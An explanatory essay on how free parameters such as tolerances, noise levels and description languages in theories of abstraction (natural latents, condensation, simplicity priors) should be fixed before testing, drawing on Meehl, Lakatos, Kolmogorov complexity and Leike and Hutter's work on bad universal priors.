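# Fixing the free parameters of theories of abstraction before testing them against each other

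## What theories of abstraction predict and what they leave open

An abstraction is a summary of a detailed system that leaves out most of the detail and still supports good predictions about some aspects of the system. Temperature is the usual example. A litre of room air holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would need six numbers for each of them (three for position, three for velocity). Predicting whether the air will warm a spoon takes only two numbers, the temperature of the air and the temperature of the spoon. This works because heat flows from the body with the higher temperature to the one with the lower, for an enormous range of bodies. Physics could have been different. In *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a world where heat always flows from red things to blue things, from blue to green, and from green to red.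 No single number per object could predict the flow there, because red would need a higher number than blue, blue a higher number than green, and green a higher number than red.

A theory of abstraction is meant to predict, from a description of a world, which summaries a learner in that world will come to use. The learner may be a person, an animal or a trained neural network. Every such theory has at least one free parameter, a quantity or choice that the theory does not determine but that must be set before the theory can predict anything. A researcher who picks the parameter's value after seeing what the learner did can make a failed prediction look like a successful one.

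### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the work on such theories starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth put forward in 2021. It has three parts:

- Pieces of the world interact with far-away pieces through low-dimensional summaries, meaning summaries of a few numbers where the pieces themselves would need very many.
- A broad class of learners ends up using these same summaries, or some of them.
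- The summaries match things and concepts that humans recognise, such as trees, cars and temperature.

The words "or some of them" allow learners to differ in which abstractions they use. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a rotating gear. One learner might track how fast the gear turns and another how hot it is, and the hypothesis allows for both. It rules out a learner that tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside the gear. The hypothesis matters for AI alignment because people care about abstractions such as their families and their status, and it would help a great deal if AI systems had the same ones.

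Chan, Lang and Jenner also distinguish the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics correctly describes those abstractions. People tend to conflate the two, but the first could be true even if every existing theory of the shared abstractions were wrong. The evidence they collected in 2023 on the first claim was mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on the composition of mathematical groups learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data. Few people work on the mathematical side. The entry *Natural abstractions* in an online review of AI safety research estimates that there are one to ten full-time researchers.

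### Measuring information in bits

The theories share a few terms from information theory, and a toy world from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) is enough to put a number on each. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then an independent, even choice between that topic's two words ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). The learner sees the words but never the topic. The topic is therefore a latent variable, or latent, which is a variable that nobody observes directly and that helps explain the observed ones.

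*Entropy* is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to determine a variable's value. The topic has an entropy of 1 bit. A single word has 2 bits, since there are four equally likely words. Two words together have only 3 bits, one for the topic they share and one more for each word.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. If the first word is "cat", the second can only be "cat" or "dog", so its entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The mutual information between the words is 1 bit.

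Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any information about the other. When the learner knows that the topic is animals, the mutual information between the two words drops from 1 bit to 0.

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. Someone who believes the two words are unrelated will use 2 bits for each, or 4 in total, when 3 would be enough, so the divergence is 1 bit. It equals the mutual information here because the wrong model's only mistake is to ignore the dependence between the words. This is why KL divergence can measure the dependence that an explanation has missed.

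Kirchner deliberately built the topic into this world. The main reason to test theories of abstraction on synthetic worlds is that the experimenter can plant such structure, and so knows the right latents and can compute entropies from the known probabilities. With photographs or ordinary text, nobody knows which latents are right, so when a theory and a learner disagree it is hard to tell which is wrong. Human concepts cannot serve as the standard, because their match with the natural summaries is one of the things being tested. In a larger world of eight positions, Kirchner planted seven yes-or-no flags, one affecting all eight positions, two affecting four positions each, and four affecting an adjacent pair each. The best features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a network's activity into many directions of which only a few are active at a time. These features got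 86% of the way to the score of the true flags. The openings of children's stories had no true flags, so Kirchner could only rank the methods. Planted worlds are also artificial, so success in them may not carry over to real data.

### Three kinds of theory

**Shortest description.** Simplicity theories predict that a learner will come to use the latents that make its data shortest to describe. In the toy world, three words take 6 bits written separately and 4 bits if one writes the topic once and then a single bit per word, so these theories predict that the learner finds the topic. The free parameter is the description language, the code or programming language in which the length is counted. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, gives the standard defence of leaving it open, which is that a programming language is worse than any rival code by at most a constant, the length of a program that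 decodes the rival, and this constant matters less and less as the data grow. But it matters a good deal when two candidate descriptions differ by only a few bits. Demski also shows that if the code can be chosen freely, a known file, such as a copy of Wikipedia, can take 0 bits, because the decoder can contain the entire text.

Sam Eisenstat's condensation (2025) also builds on code length, but it counts the bits that someone must read to answer questions about parts of the data, whereas ordinary compression counts the bits needed to store all of it. Eisenstat proved that two ways of organising the same data will have nearly the same latents if both come close enough to the fewest possible bits read. How close they must come remains a matter of choice. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat concedes that one recent definition involved "many somewhat arbitrary choices",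 such as using one bound for several quite different quantities.

**Natural latents.** This theory's prediction depends on how parts of the world relate to each other, not on code length. A natural latent explains all the dependence between the parts, and an observer can recover it from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no information about the molecules in another, and any one chunk is enough to work out the temperature. The topic in the toy world also meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to share natural latents because of a theorem about two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, each with latents that fully explain the dependence between the parts. If one agent's latent is natural,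 it is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's latents, whatever those are, and no other kind of latent has that guarantee.

Outside toy worlds the conditions hold only approximately. A chunk of gas, for example, gives a very precise estimate of the temperature but not its exact value. Two errors measure the shortfall in bits. The mediation error is the dependence that the latent leaves unexplained, and the redundancy error is the information in the latent that one part alone does not reveal. Wentworth and Lorell proved their theorems for errors of any size, but the guarantee weakens as the errors grow. The mathematics does not set the tolerance, which is the point at which a latent stops being natural, so whoever applies the theory has to choose it.

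**Sufficient information.** Statisticians call a summary sufficient when it keeps everything the full data reveal about a chosen target. For a thousand flips of a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, and the order of the flips adds nothing. Theories of this third kind use a target that is far away or in the future and predict that learners keep whatever still affects it. In an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, the position and direction of a cat matter to a mouse running from it, but the movements of the cat's individual hairs don't, because noise washes out their effects before they could reach the mouse.

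The free parameter is the noise level, the amount of randomness assumed between the system and the target. With no noise, every molecule of a gas has some bearing on the gas's later state, so a sufficient summary would have to keep practically everything. Enough noise lets no information through, leaving nothing to summarise. The parameter is easy to overlook because it often appears as a remark about distance or time. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) records a conversation in which Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only for creatures who care about large-scale patterns. Wentworth disagreed, saying that pressure, temperature and volume summarise the relevant information in the earlier state even for predicting one particular particle's later position, so long as the two times are not too close together. But over a picosecond the particle's own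 velocity is a much better guide, so requiring the times to be "not too close" amounts to assuming a noise level.

In the toy world, all three kinds of theory pick out the topic. Kirchner trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on data from this world and could read the topic off the network's internal activity with perfect accuracy. This result is encouraging for all three kinds of theory, but it doesn't help choose between them.

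### Theory, world and measurement

Suppose now that each word in the toy world has a 10% chance of coming from the wrong topic's list. A single word then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the topic, which is the topic's redundancy error. The topic still counts as a natural latent if the tolerance is 0.5 bits, but not if it is 0.1 bits.

The 10% share of stray words is an adjustable quantity of the world, set by the experimenter and the same for every theory. The tolerance is a parameter of one theory. They are easy to confuse because changing either can turn a "no" into a "yes". For example, reducing the stray words to 1% lowers the error to 0.08 bits, which passes even the stricter tolerance. Loosening the tolerance changes only the verdict, but reducing the stray words also changes the world, so a learner might well behave differently.

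The choice of measurement can also change the result, as Kirchner found in the original, tidy world. Computing a condensation score for the trained network requires deciding which words the topic feature is about. Under a mutual information rule, it is about all three words. Another common rule is to delete the feature and see which of the network's predictions get worse. This gives only the second and third words, because the network reads from left to right and has no information about the topic until it has read the first. Under this second rule, a question about the first two words takes 4 bits to answer when 3 should be enough, so the network appears to have stored the concept badly, even though the world, the network and the theory are the same. Kirchner used mutual information because it worked on the toy world, and admits that this "is not a great justification".

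A quantity of the world and a choice of measurement can even have the same value. In Kirchner's eight-position world, each planted flag is on 15% of the time. Scoring the features required choosing a threshold, the share of inputs on which a feature should count as "on", and the sparse autoencoder scored best with the threshold at 15%. The agreement is informative only because Kirchner tried a range of thresholds instead of simply setting the threshold to the known rate.

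The choice of how to divide the world into parts is harder to classify. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two agents agree on a division, and they point out that it affects the results. For a thousand rolls of a biased die, the guaranteed error bounds are poor if each roll is a part, but likely to be much better if the rolls are grouped into two parts of five hundred. When Kirchner cut random twelve-token windows out of web text and treated each position as a part, no method found any useful shared concepts, which may only mean that positions were the wrong parts for such text. Because the division changes what the theory predicts, it belongs with the theory's free parameters, though experimenters may well think of it as a step in preparing the data.

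## How an adjustable theory can fit any result

Suppose a researcher trains a network on the toy world with 10% stray words and finds that the network uses the topic. The theory of natural latents accounts for this if the tolerance is 0.5 bits, because the topic then counts as natural. If the network had not used the topic, the researcher could have set the tolerance at 0.1 bits, and the theory would have accounted for that result too.

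The complaint against adjustable theories generalises this example:

1. The theory predicts something only once its parameter has a value.
2. For every possible result, there is some value at which the theory predicts that result.
3. The researcher chooses the value after seeing the result.
4. So the fit between theory and result gives the theory no support.

Some adjustable theories can't fit every result, and even the one in the example can't in some experiments, because some predictions hold whatever value the parameter has. Suppose a learner uses a latent exactly when the latent's errors are within the tolerance. Cutting the stray words from 10% to 1% lowers the topic's error, so any tolerance that allows the topic at 10% also allows it at 1%. A network that used the topic at 10% but ignored it at 1% would contradict the theory at every tolerance.

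A parameter that can fit any single result may therefore fail to fit several at once. With ten worlds, each with a different share of stray words, there are 1,024 possible patterns of "uses the topic" and "ignores it". A theory with one tolerance for all ten worlds can fit only 11 of them, because a tolerance can only separate the tidier worlds from the messier ones. If the researcher may pick a new tolerance for each world, the theory can fit all 1,024.

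Whether the result influenced the choice of tolerance also matters more than when the choice was made. Someone can pick the tolerance after the experiment, as long as they don't know how it came out. But picking it before the experiment may be wrong if the choice is based on a trial run in the same world.

"No support" is a little too strong, because an adjustable theory becomes more credible relative to a rival that wrongly predicted a different result. It does not become more credible relative to the view that all results were equally likely.

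### What would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Critics have made much the same complaint about the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* asks when two learners with different abstractions would count as a refutation, and lists four excuses a defender might offer. The learners may have different senses (a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the abstraction "blue"), different environments, different amounts of memory and computing power, or different goals. To illustrate different goals, the paper describes an imaginary game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a black square with a white rim. The paper predicts that the first player will learn "top half" and the second "middle square", even if the players are otherwise identical.

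A defender who accepts all four excuses can claim very little. The critic calls the extreme case the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which says that learners will share abstractions if the learners are the same in every respect.

The defenders who replied in the comments did not accept all four. One of them required only that the learners share most of their environment, and argued that different senses just make agreement take longer. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. This defender said that a failure to converge under different constraints or goals would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. The same defender predicted that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so finding learners whose abstractions vary along a continuum would be evidence against it.

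These are real commitments, but both leave something adjustable. The defender expects convergence only from learners with "fairly general-purpose capabilities", and doesn't say how general. That is harmless if researchers measure capability separately, say by scores on a wide range of tasks. If they conclude that a learner lacks capability because it doesn't use the natural abstractions, there can never be a counterexample. Chan, Lang and Jenner list discreteness among the hypothesis's claims but add that nobody should expect it to be perfect, since slightly different abstractions may be best for different learners. The claim is that the differences are very small, but it doesn't include a number.

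Another commenter argued that whether "top half" is natural depends on where one draws the boundary of nature. It isn't natural if nature is only the grid, because it comes from a player's goal, but it is if nature includes the player. A defender who can choose the boundary after the game can therefore explain either result. The same argument also leads to a testable prediction. If both players share a board, each should learn the other's abstractions, because each needs to predict what the other will do.

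The critic then asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A defender's answer was different AI systems failing to converge when researchers analyse them in terms of natural latents, or of the similar boundaries known as Markov blankets. But the defender thought the hypothesis was true only under a restricted set of assumptions, "the question being how restricted that is". A colleague of the critic proposed a more promising test. Researchers would measure how much two learners differ in their goals and in their abstractions, and predict that only an exponentially large difference in goals will change the abstractions much. The critic knew of no work that had tried this.

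Chan, Lang and Jenner were more worried in 2023 about the lack of experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major tests, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They also noted that the choice of variables can decide the result. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of some point, each one's position reveals which side the other is on, so the pair contains redundant information. Physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundant information disappears.

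Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours variables that each describe one small region of space. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because a centre of mass is a reasonable variable and can depend on particles that are far apart. Wentworth also reported some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and explained that they were meant to find the right theory quickly, not to produce a defensible proof. It was hard to know whether experiments on the unsettled details of the theory were measuring the right thing. Using experiments this way is sensible when developing a theory, but a result that helped to shape a theory can't also serve as a test of it, so by 2023 the hypothesis had faced hardly any tests.

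Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* against the claim that all sufficiently capable systems, whether brains or artificial networks, converge on universal representations.

### Good fits and risky predictions

Psychologists have long argued about adjustable theories. According to Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), a good fit leaves out three things readers need to know: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely those results were to begin with. The third is easy to forget. A theory may rule out a great many results and still be at no risk of failing, if nobody would have expected any of them anyway.

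Rodgers and Rowe responded with six lasting theories that, they argued, had won their first support from good fits alone. Roberts and Pashler rejected all six examples in their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*. They argued that the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, had clearly limited what could happen, so the data might well have contradicted them. They found various flaws in the three from psychology. They thought it possible that there were no such theories.

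The more exact a theory's predictions are, the more easily they can turn out wrong. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) observed that psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. But almost any two groups differ slightly on almost anything. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, Meehl and David Lykken found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs they could form from 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. With enough data, some difference will nearly always appear, and a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly half the time. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on the 17th of April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

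Physical theories usually predict a number. Better instruments narrow the range of results that agree with that number, so they make the test harder to pass, whereas in psychology they make the predicted difference easier to find. Physicists also fit parameters to data, as Meehl acknowledged, but even then their theories predict the form of a curve, which most possible data would not fit.

Like the forecast of rain, the prediction that a network will represent the topic "to some extent" has little risk of being wrong, because a sensitive enough measurement may find a trace of almost any feature of the training data. A prediction of how strongly the network will represent the topic is much riskier, even if it isn't very precise. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl recommended numerical predictions, even with rough margins of error, and predictions of ranges, orderings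 or the shapes of curves where a theory can't supply numbers. Meehl thought that without such tests, theories in the softer parts of psychology were neither confirmed nor refuted, and people lost interest in them.

### Blaming another assumption

A theory with a fixed numerical prediction can still escape refutation if its defenders blame a failed test on something else. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues imagine testing the theory that coffee makes people alert by having people play a game. The players do worse after coffee because it makes some of them jittery. Many people would keep the theory and conclude that the game was a bad measure of alertness.

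An experiment always tests a theory together with auxiliary assumptions that connect it to the data, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. This is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. For a theory of abstraction, the auxiliary assumptions include that the network has trained long enough and that the measurement would find the latent if it were there.

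In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory by revising the assumptions around it. He called a series of revisions progressive if each version predicts more than the one before and at least some of the new predictions come true. He called the series degenerating if the revisions only explain failures away.

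One of Lakatos's examples is William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and looked for better ways to purify them, but the number stayed the same, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the theory to be without foundation. The mistake was assuming that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school developed the idea that two elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical methods. Chlorine is a mixture of such elements, and 35.5 is their average weight. Rescuing Prout's idea in this way was legitimate because it also led to a new prediction, that physical methods would separate elements that chemical methods could not.

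But it took about a century, which shows the weakness of Lakatos's standard. Researchers can often reach a clear verdict only in hindsight, and Lakatos himself thought that people recognise crucial experiments as crucial only decades later. Meehl later proposed a condition that researchers can apply sooner. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of notes on Meehl's 1990 paper of that name, explains that a failed theory is worth amending if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that succeeded. Theories of abstraction probably haven't made many such predictions so far.

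Unlike an assumption about the purity of chlorine, which chemists can investigate separately, a tolerance is not true or false. But a researcher can still revise it in a way that Lakatos would accept. A tolerance of 0.5 bits puts the dividing line at about 11% stray words. A researcher who adopts it after seeing a network use the topic at 10% must now predict that a network will ignore the topic at 25%, where the error is 0.81 bits. If the network uses the topic there too, and the researcher just raises the tolerance to 0.9 bits, the theory has started to degenerate.

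### The price of flexibility

We can use Bayesian probability to calculate how much a theory loses by being adjustable. Suppose an experiment produces a score from 0 to 1, such as how well a planted latent explains a network's activity. A fixed theory predicts a score between 0.6 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely. Its probability density, or probability per unit of the scale, is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 inside the range and 0 outside.

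An adjustable theory has a parameter with ten possible values, each of which puts the window over a different tenth of the scale. For any given score, one value gives a density of 10 and the other nine give 0, so the average is 1 if all ten values were equally plausible beforehand. This average, weighted by how plausible each value was before the result, is the theory's *marginal likelihood*.

Under Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of their probability densities at that result. A score of 0.64 therefore favours the fixed theory by ten to one, while a score of 0.31 refutes it and leaves the adjustable theory standing. A researcher who chooses the parameter after seeing the 0.64 uses the density at the best value, which is 10, instead of the average density, which is 1. This makes the two theories appear to have done equally well, even though only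 the fixed theory could have failed.

The advantage shrinks as the window widens. A theory that predicts only that the score will be in the upper half of the scale has a density of 2 there, so success favours it by just two to one, as with the rain in April. Real predictions rarely rule out every score outside the window. If the fixed theory gives a 95% chance to its window, which covers a tenth of the scale, and spreads the other 5% evenly over the rest, a score inside the window favours it by 9.5 to one and a score outside counts against it by 18 to one.

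Researchers also have to set the weights without looking at the result. Otherwise, someone who has seen the 0.64 can decide that the matching value was by far the most plausible all along, which pushes the adjustable theory's density back up towards 10.

A second experiment can test the adjustable theory as strictly as the fixed one. A score of 0.64 in the first experiment rules out all but one of the adjustable theory's ten parameter values. If the remaining value also applies to the next experiment, both theories predict a score between 0.6 and 0.7, and a score in that range leaves the odds at ten to one in favor of the fixed theory. If the adjustable theory's defenders instead choose a new value for each experiment, those odds grow to a hundred to one after two such scores and a thousand to one after three.

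An adjustable theory may still be true. The ten-to-one factor only changes the odds, and someone who started out thinking the adjustable theory twenty times as likely as the fixed one should still favour it by two to one after the first hit. Having a free parameter is not enough reason to reject a theory, but the fit is no reason to believe it when the theory would have fitted any other score equally well.

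A failed fixed prediction refutes only the combination of the theory and the chosen parameter value. If a researcher commits to a tolerance of 0.5 bits and the network ignores the topic at 10% stray words, the theory is wrong at that tolerance but might still be right at 0.1 bits. To refute it at every tolerance, the researcher needs results from at least two worlds, because some tolerance will always fit the result from a single world.

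## The description language of simplicity theories

A tolerance is a single number, so a few worlds are enough to test every value of it. A description language is a much bigger choice because it fixes the length of every possible description. Two researchers who hold the same simplicity theory and study the same network can therefore make opposite predictions by choosing different languages, without either making a mistake.

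### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The description length of some data is the number of bits in a message from which a fixed decoder can rebuild the data exactly. If the decoder is a computer, the message is a program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *s* on a computer *U*, written K_U(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *s*. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

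No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A program that produces some data sets an upper limit on the data's complexity, but we usually can't rule out a shorter program.

The definition depends on the computer, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. A universal computer can imitate any other computer *V* if its program starts with a suitable prefix. Let K_U(*V*) be the length of the shortest such prefix. Then

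K_U(*s*) ≤ K_U(*V*) + K_V(*s*).

Putting the prefix in front of *V*'s shortest program for *s* gives a program that makes *U* print *s*, so *U*'s shortest program for *s* can't be longer than this one. The same argument works with *U* and *V* swapped. A string's complexities on two universal computers therefore differ by at most the length of the longer prefix, a constant that is the same for every string.

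The theorem sets no limit on the size of the constant. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example, in which a computer is built to print the results of a million coin tosses when its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, the computer ignores the 1 and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. The rigged computer is therefore universal. The million random bits have a complexity of 1 on the rigged computer and about a million on the ordinary one. The theorem still holds, because the ordinary computer needs all million bits to imitate the rigged one.

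Nobody would choose the rigged computer, but much smaller constants can also cause problems. In the toy world, naming the topic saves 2 bits per three-word sequence. If stating the rule about topics takes 1,000 more bits in one language than in another, it takes 500 sequences to make up the difference. Andrei Kolmogorov suggested in 1965 that reasonable languages would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is negligible for an encyclopedia, but in a small synthetic world it can be larger than every difference the researcher cares about.

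### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that even the choice of basic words can matter. His example uses an arbitrary future date, here the start of 2030. An object is *grue* if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. *Bleen* has the same definition with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

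"Grue" is more complicated than "green" only in a language whose basic words are "green" and "blue", where the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so in that language it is the definition of "green" that mentions a date.

Suppose a basic colour word takes 3 bits and the clause about the date takes 20. In our language, "green" takes 3 bits and "grue" takes 26, because its definition uses two colour words and the clause. In many simplicity theories, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so the 23-bit difference makes the green hypothesis about eight million times as probable as the grue one. In the other language, the grue hypothesis is more probable by the same factor.

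In this case, evidence will settle the matter. If the first new emerald of 2030 is green, the grue hypothesis is false in both languages, whatever odds it started with. When hypotheses give only probabilities, the evidence builds up more slowly. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, each flip favours the correct hypothesis over the fair-coin hypothesis by about 0.12 bits on average. It therefore takes about 200 flips to overcome a handicap of 23 bits, and about 8,400 to overcome one of 1,000 bits.

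### Three bits, any two of which fix the third

Two fair coins, *A* and *B*, land independently, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. A third bit, *C*, is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, so *C* = *A* xor *B*. Only four combinations of the three bits can occur (000, 011, 101 and 110), and all four are equally likely.

*A* and *B* seem basic and *C* seems derived only because of how the example was told. *B* is also 1 exactly when *A* and *C* differ, and *A* is 1 exactly when *B* and *C* differ, so someone who saw only the data could start with any two of the bits and derive the third. Each of the three descriptions needs 2 bits per observation and one rule, and all three give the same probability to every possible set of data.

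In a language that treats the three names alike, the descriptions have the same length. In a language with built-in symbols for *A* and *B* but not for *C*, the description that derives *C* is shorter, perhaps by 10 bits. After a million observations each description is about two million bits long, but the difference is still 10 bits, because every observation adds the same amount to all three.

The contrast with the emeralds matters for theories of abstraction because, when hypotheses predict different data, the evidence against the wrong one keeps growing, and the constant by which description lengths differ between languages eventually stops mattering. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, from the 1960s, gives weight to every program that could have produced the data, and more weight to shorter programs. Its prior probabilities depend on the choice of machine, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff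 Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the eventual irrelevance of the constant as a response to this problem. The number of mistakes the method makes on a sequence generated by some program has a limit that depends on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction and compression work, in this sense, with any universal machine.

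But theories of abstraction mostly compare representations, which are different ways to organise the same predictions. Two learners can predict the same data equally well with different latents, and a theory of abstraction is supposed to predict which latents they will have. If the theory ranks one representation above another because it is 10 bits shorter in the chosen language, no amount of data will make that ranking independent of the language.

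A researcher can sometimes change the world so that the representations have different description lengths. Suppose *A* is 0 in 90% of observations, and the language must encode each basic variable separately. Encoding *A* then takes 0.47 bits on average. Starting from *A* and *B*, or from *A* and *C*, takes 1.47 bits per observation, whereas starting from *B* and *C* takes 2. The total difference grows by 0.53 bits with every observation, so the theory can predict that a learner will treat *A* as basic. It still doesn't predict whether the other basic variable will be *B* or *C*.

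The order in which a network reads the variables may also break the tie, even though that order is not part of the distribution. A network that reads *A*, *B* and *C* in that order and predicts each bit from the earlier ones has to compute *C* from *A* and *B*. If the researcher moves *C* to the front, the network has to compute *B* from *C* and *A* instead. A result from only one order would therefore be weak evidence that *C* is simpler to derive than *B*.

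### Attempts to remove the choice

Müller looked for a way to rule out computers like the rigged one. An ordinary computer needs a million particular bits to imitate the rigged computer, which needs only a single 1 to imitate the ordinary one. Müller hoped that unnatural computers would be hard to imitate in general. When a universal computer is fed random bits, after each bit it treats the rest of its input exactly as some other computer would, so the bits trace out a walk from computer to computer. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all computers, and there would be no need to choose one.

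The walk doesn't settle into a stable set of weights. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. The chance of moving from one computer to the next is 1/2 at the first link, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. A walk that enters at the start has at least a 28.9% chance of following the chain forever. As a result, the long-run share of every computer is zero. Some smaller families of computers do have natural weights, but someone has to choose the family.

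Müller also argued that every other attempt will fail, because the same objects can have different names. To describe the state of a gas, one could list all the positions and then all the velocities, or the reverse. Each format turns the same state into a different string with a different complexity, and a method that uses only the strings can't determine which format is right. "Green" and "grue" differ in a similar way. Unlike the result about the walk, this is an argument, not a theorem about all possible methods. It is also weaker in an experiment, where the researcher chooses the format of the learner's data. But fixing the format doesn't help with the three bits, because swapping the names *B* and *C* leaves the data unchanged.

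Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied how a bad choice of universal machine affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They showed that for any computable way of behaving, some universal machine will make AIXI stick to it. That machine gives a very short program to an environment that acts normally while the agent behaves in the chosen way, but permanently stops giving reward if the agent does anything else. AIXI deviates only if it already expects very little reward from following the chosen behaviour. For example, if the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen behaviour gets every third bit right, AIXI will stick to that behaviour and score worse than random guessing.

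More data don't help AIXI, for the same reason they don't help with the three bits. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as the normal ones, so nothing the agent sees can be evidence against it.

In 2005 Hutter proposed allowing only languages that have a short translator to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference language. Their calculations of translator lengths also suggest that a bad language can pass this test. For an agent that departs from the chosen behaviour when its expected reward falls below one in a thousand, the harmful machine can imitate the normal one with just 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the chosen behaviour, but that is short if the behaviour is something like "do nothing".

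These results are a serious problem for the claim that simplicity is objective, but an experiment only needs a description language that is public and that the researcher chooses without knowing the result. It doesn't have to be the one natural language. As with a tolerance, a failed prediction then refutes only the combination of theory and language. Researchers can also compute description lengths in several reasonable languages, and if all of them give the same ranking, there is no need to argue about which to use.

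A researcher can fit the language to the learner only up to a point, because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about a broad class of learners. It seems sensible to count as simple whatever a transformer learns easily, which a researcher could measure on separate tasks. But if a simplicity theory needs a new language for each type of network, its success provides little evidence about whether those networks share abstractions.

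### Natural latents measured by program length

Wentworth and Lorell combined natural latents and program length in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. In the story, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves the right kind of drink. Both are Solomonoff inductors, ideal reasoners that use Solomonoff's method. The bartender could easily have served the wrong kind, since the customer might have been sorting drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content. The puzzle is how they can agree on a category after a single example.

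In the simplest version there is only one kind of drink. Each drink the two have seen is a string of data, and each reasoner looks for a shared string, Λ, that combines with a separate string of details for each drink to reproduce the data. There are two conditions:

- Λ and all the details together are within ε bits of the shortest description of this form for the whole set. This plays the part of mediation, because anything that several drinks have in common has to go into Λ to avoid repetition.
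- For each drink, Λ and some string of details are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone. This plays the part of redundancy, because Λ can't contain anything that is irrelevant to one of the drinks.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Λ meets the first condition and Λ′ meets the second, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(*x*)).

The left side is the length of the shortest program that prints Λ′ when given Λ, and *x* is the full set of data. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of". If both reasoners' strings meet both conditions, each reasoner can compute the other's string from their own, so they have nearly the same concept.

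The proof assumes that both reasoners use the same machine. In a footnote, Wentworth and Lorell add that different machines are easy to allow for by including in ε and ε′ the length of the program needed to simulate one machine on the other. This is correct, but it makes the choice of language part of the error. The larger error is acceptable for their purposes because they are mainly interested in large, rich pieces of data. If simulation adds 500 bits to each error, the guarantee allows a gap of at least 1,000 bits, which is small if the shared string is 100,000 bits long. But the topic in the toy world is a single bit, which a program can print without any help from Λ, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a latent that small.

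One reader of the post asked what the hidden multiple depends on. Another wanted a rigorous example and suggested making one by running a fairly complex program many times, each time on a new long random string. With high probability, the program should be a natural latent of its outputs. A researcher could use the same method to create a latent large enough for the theorem to apply.

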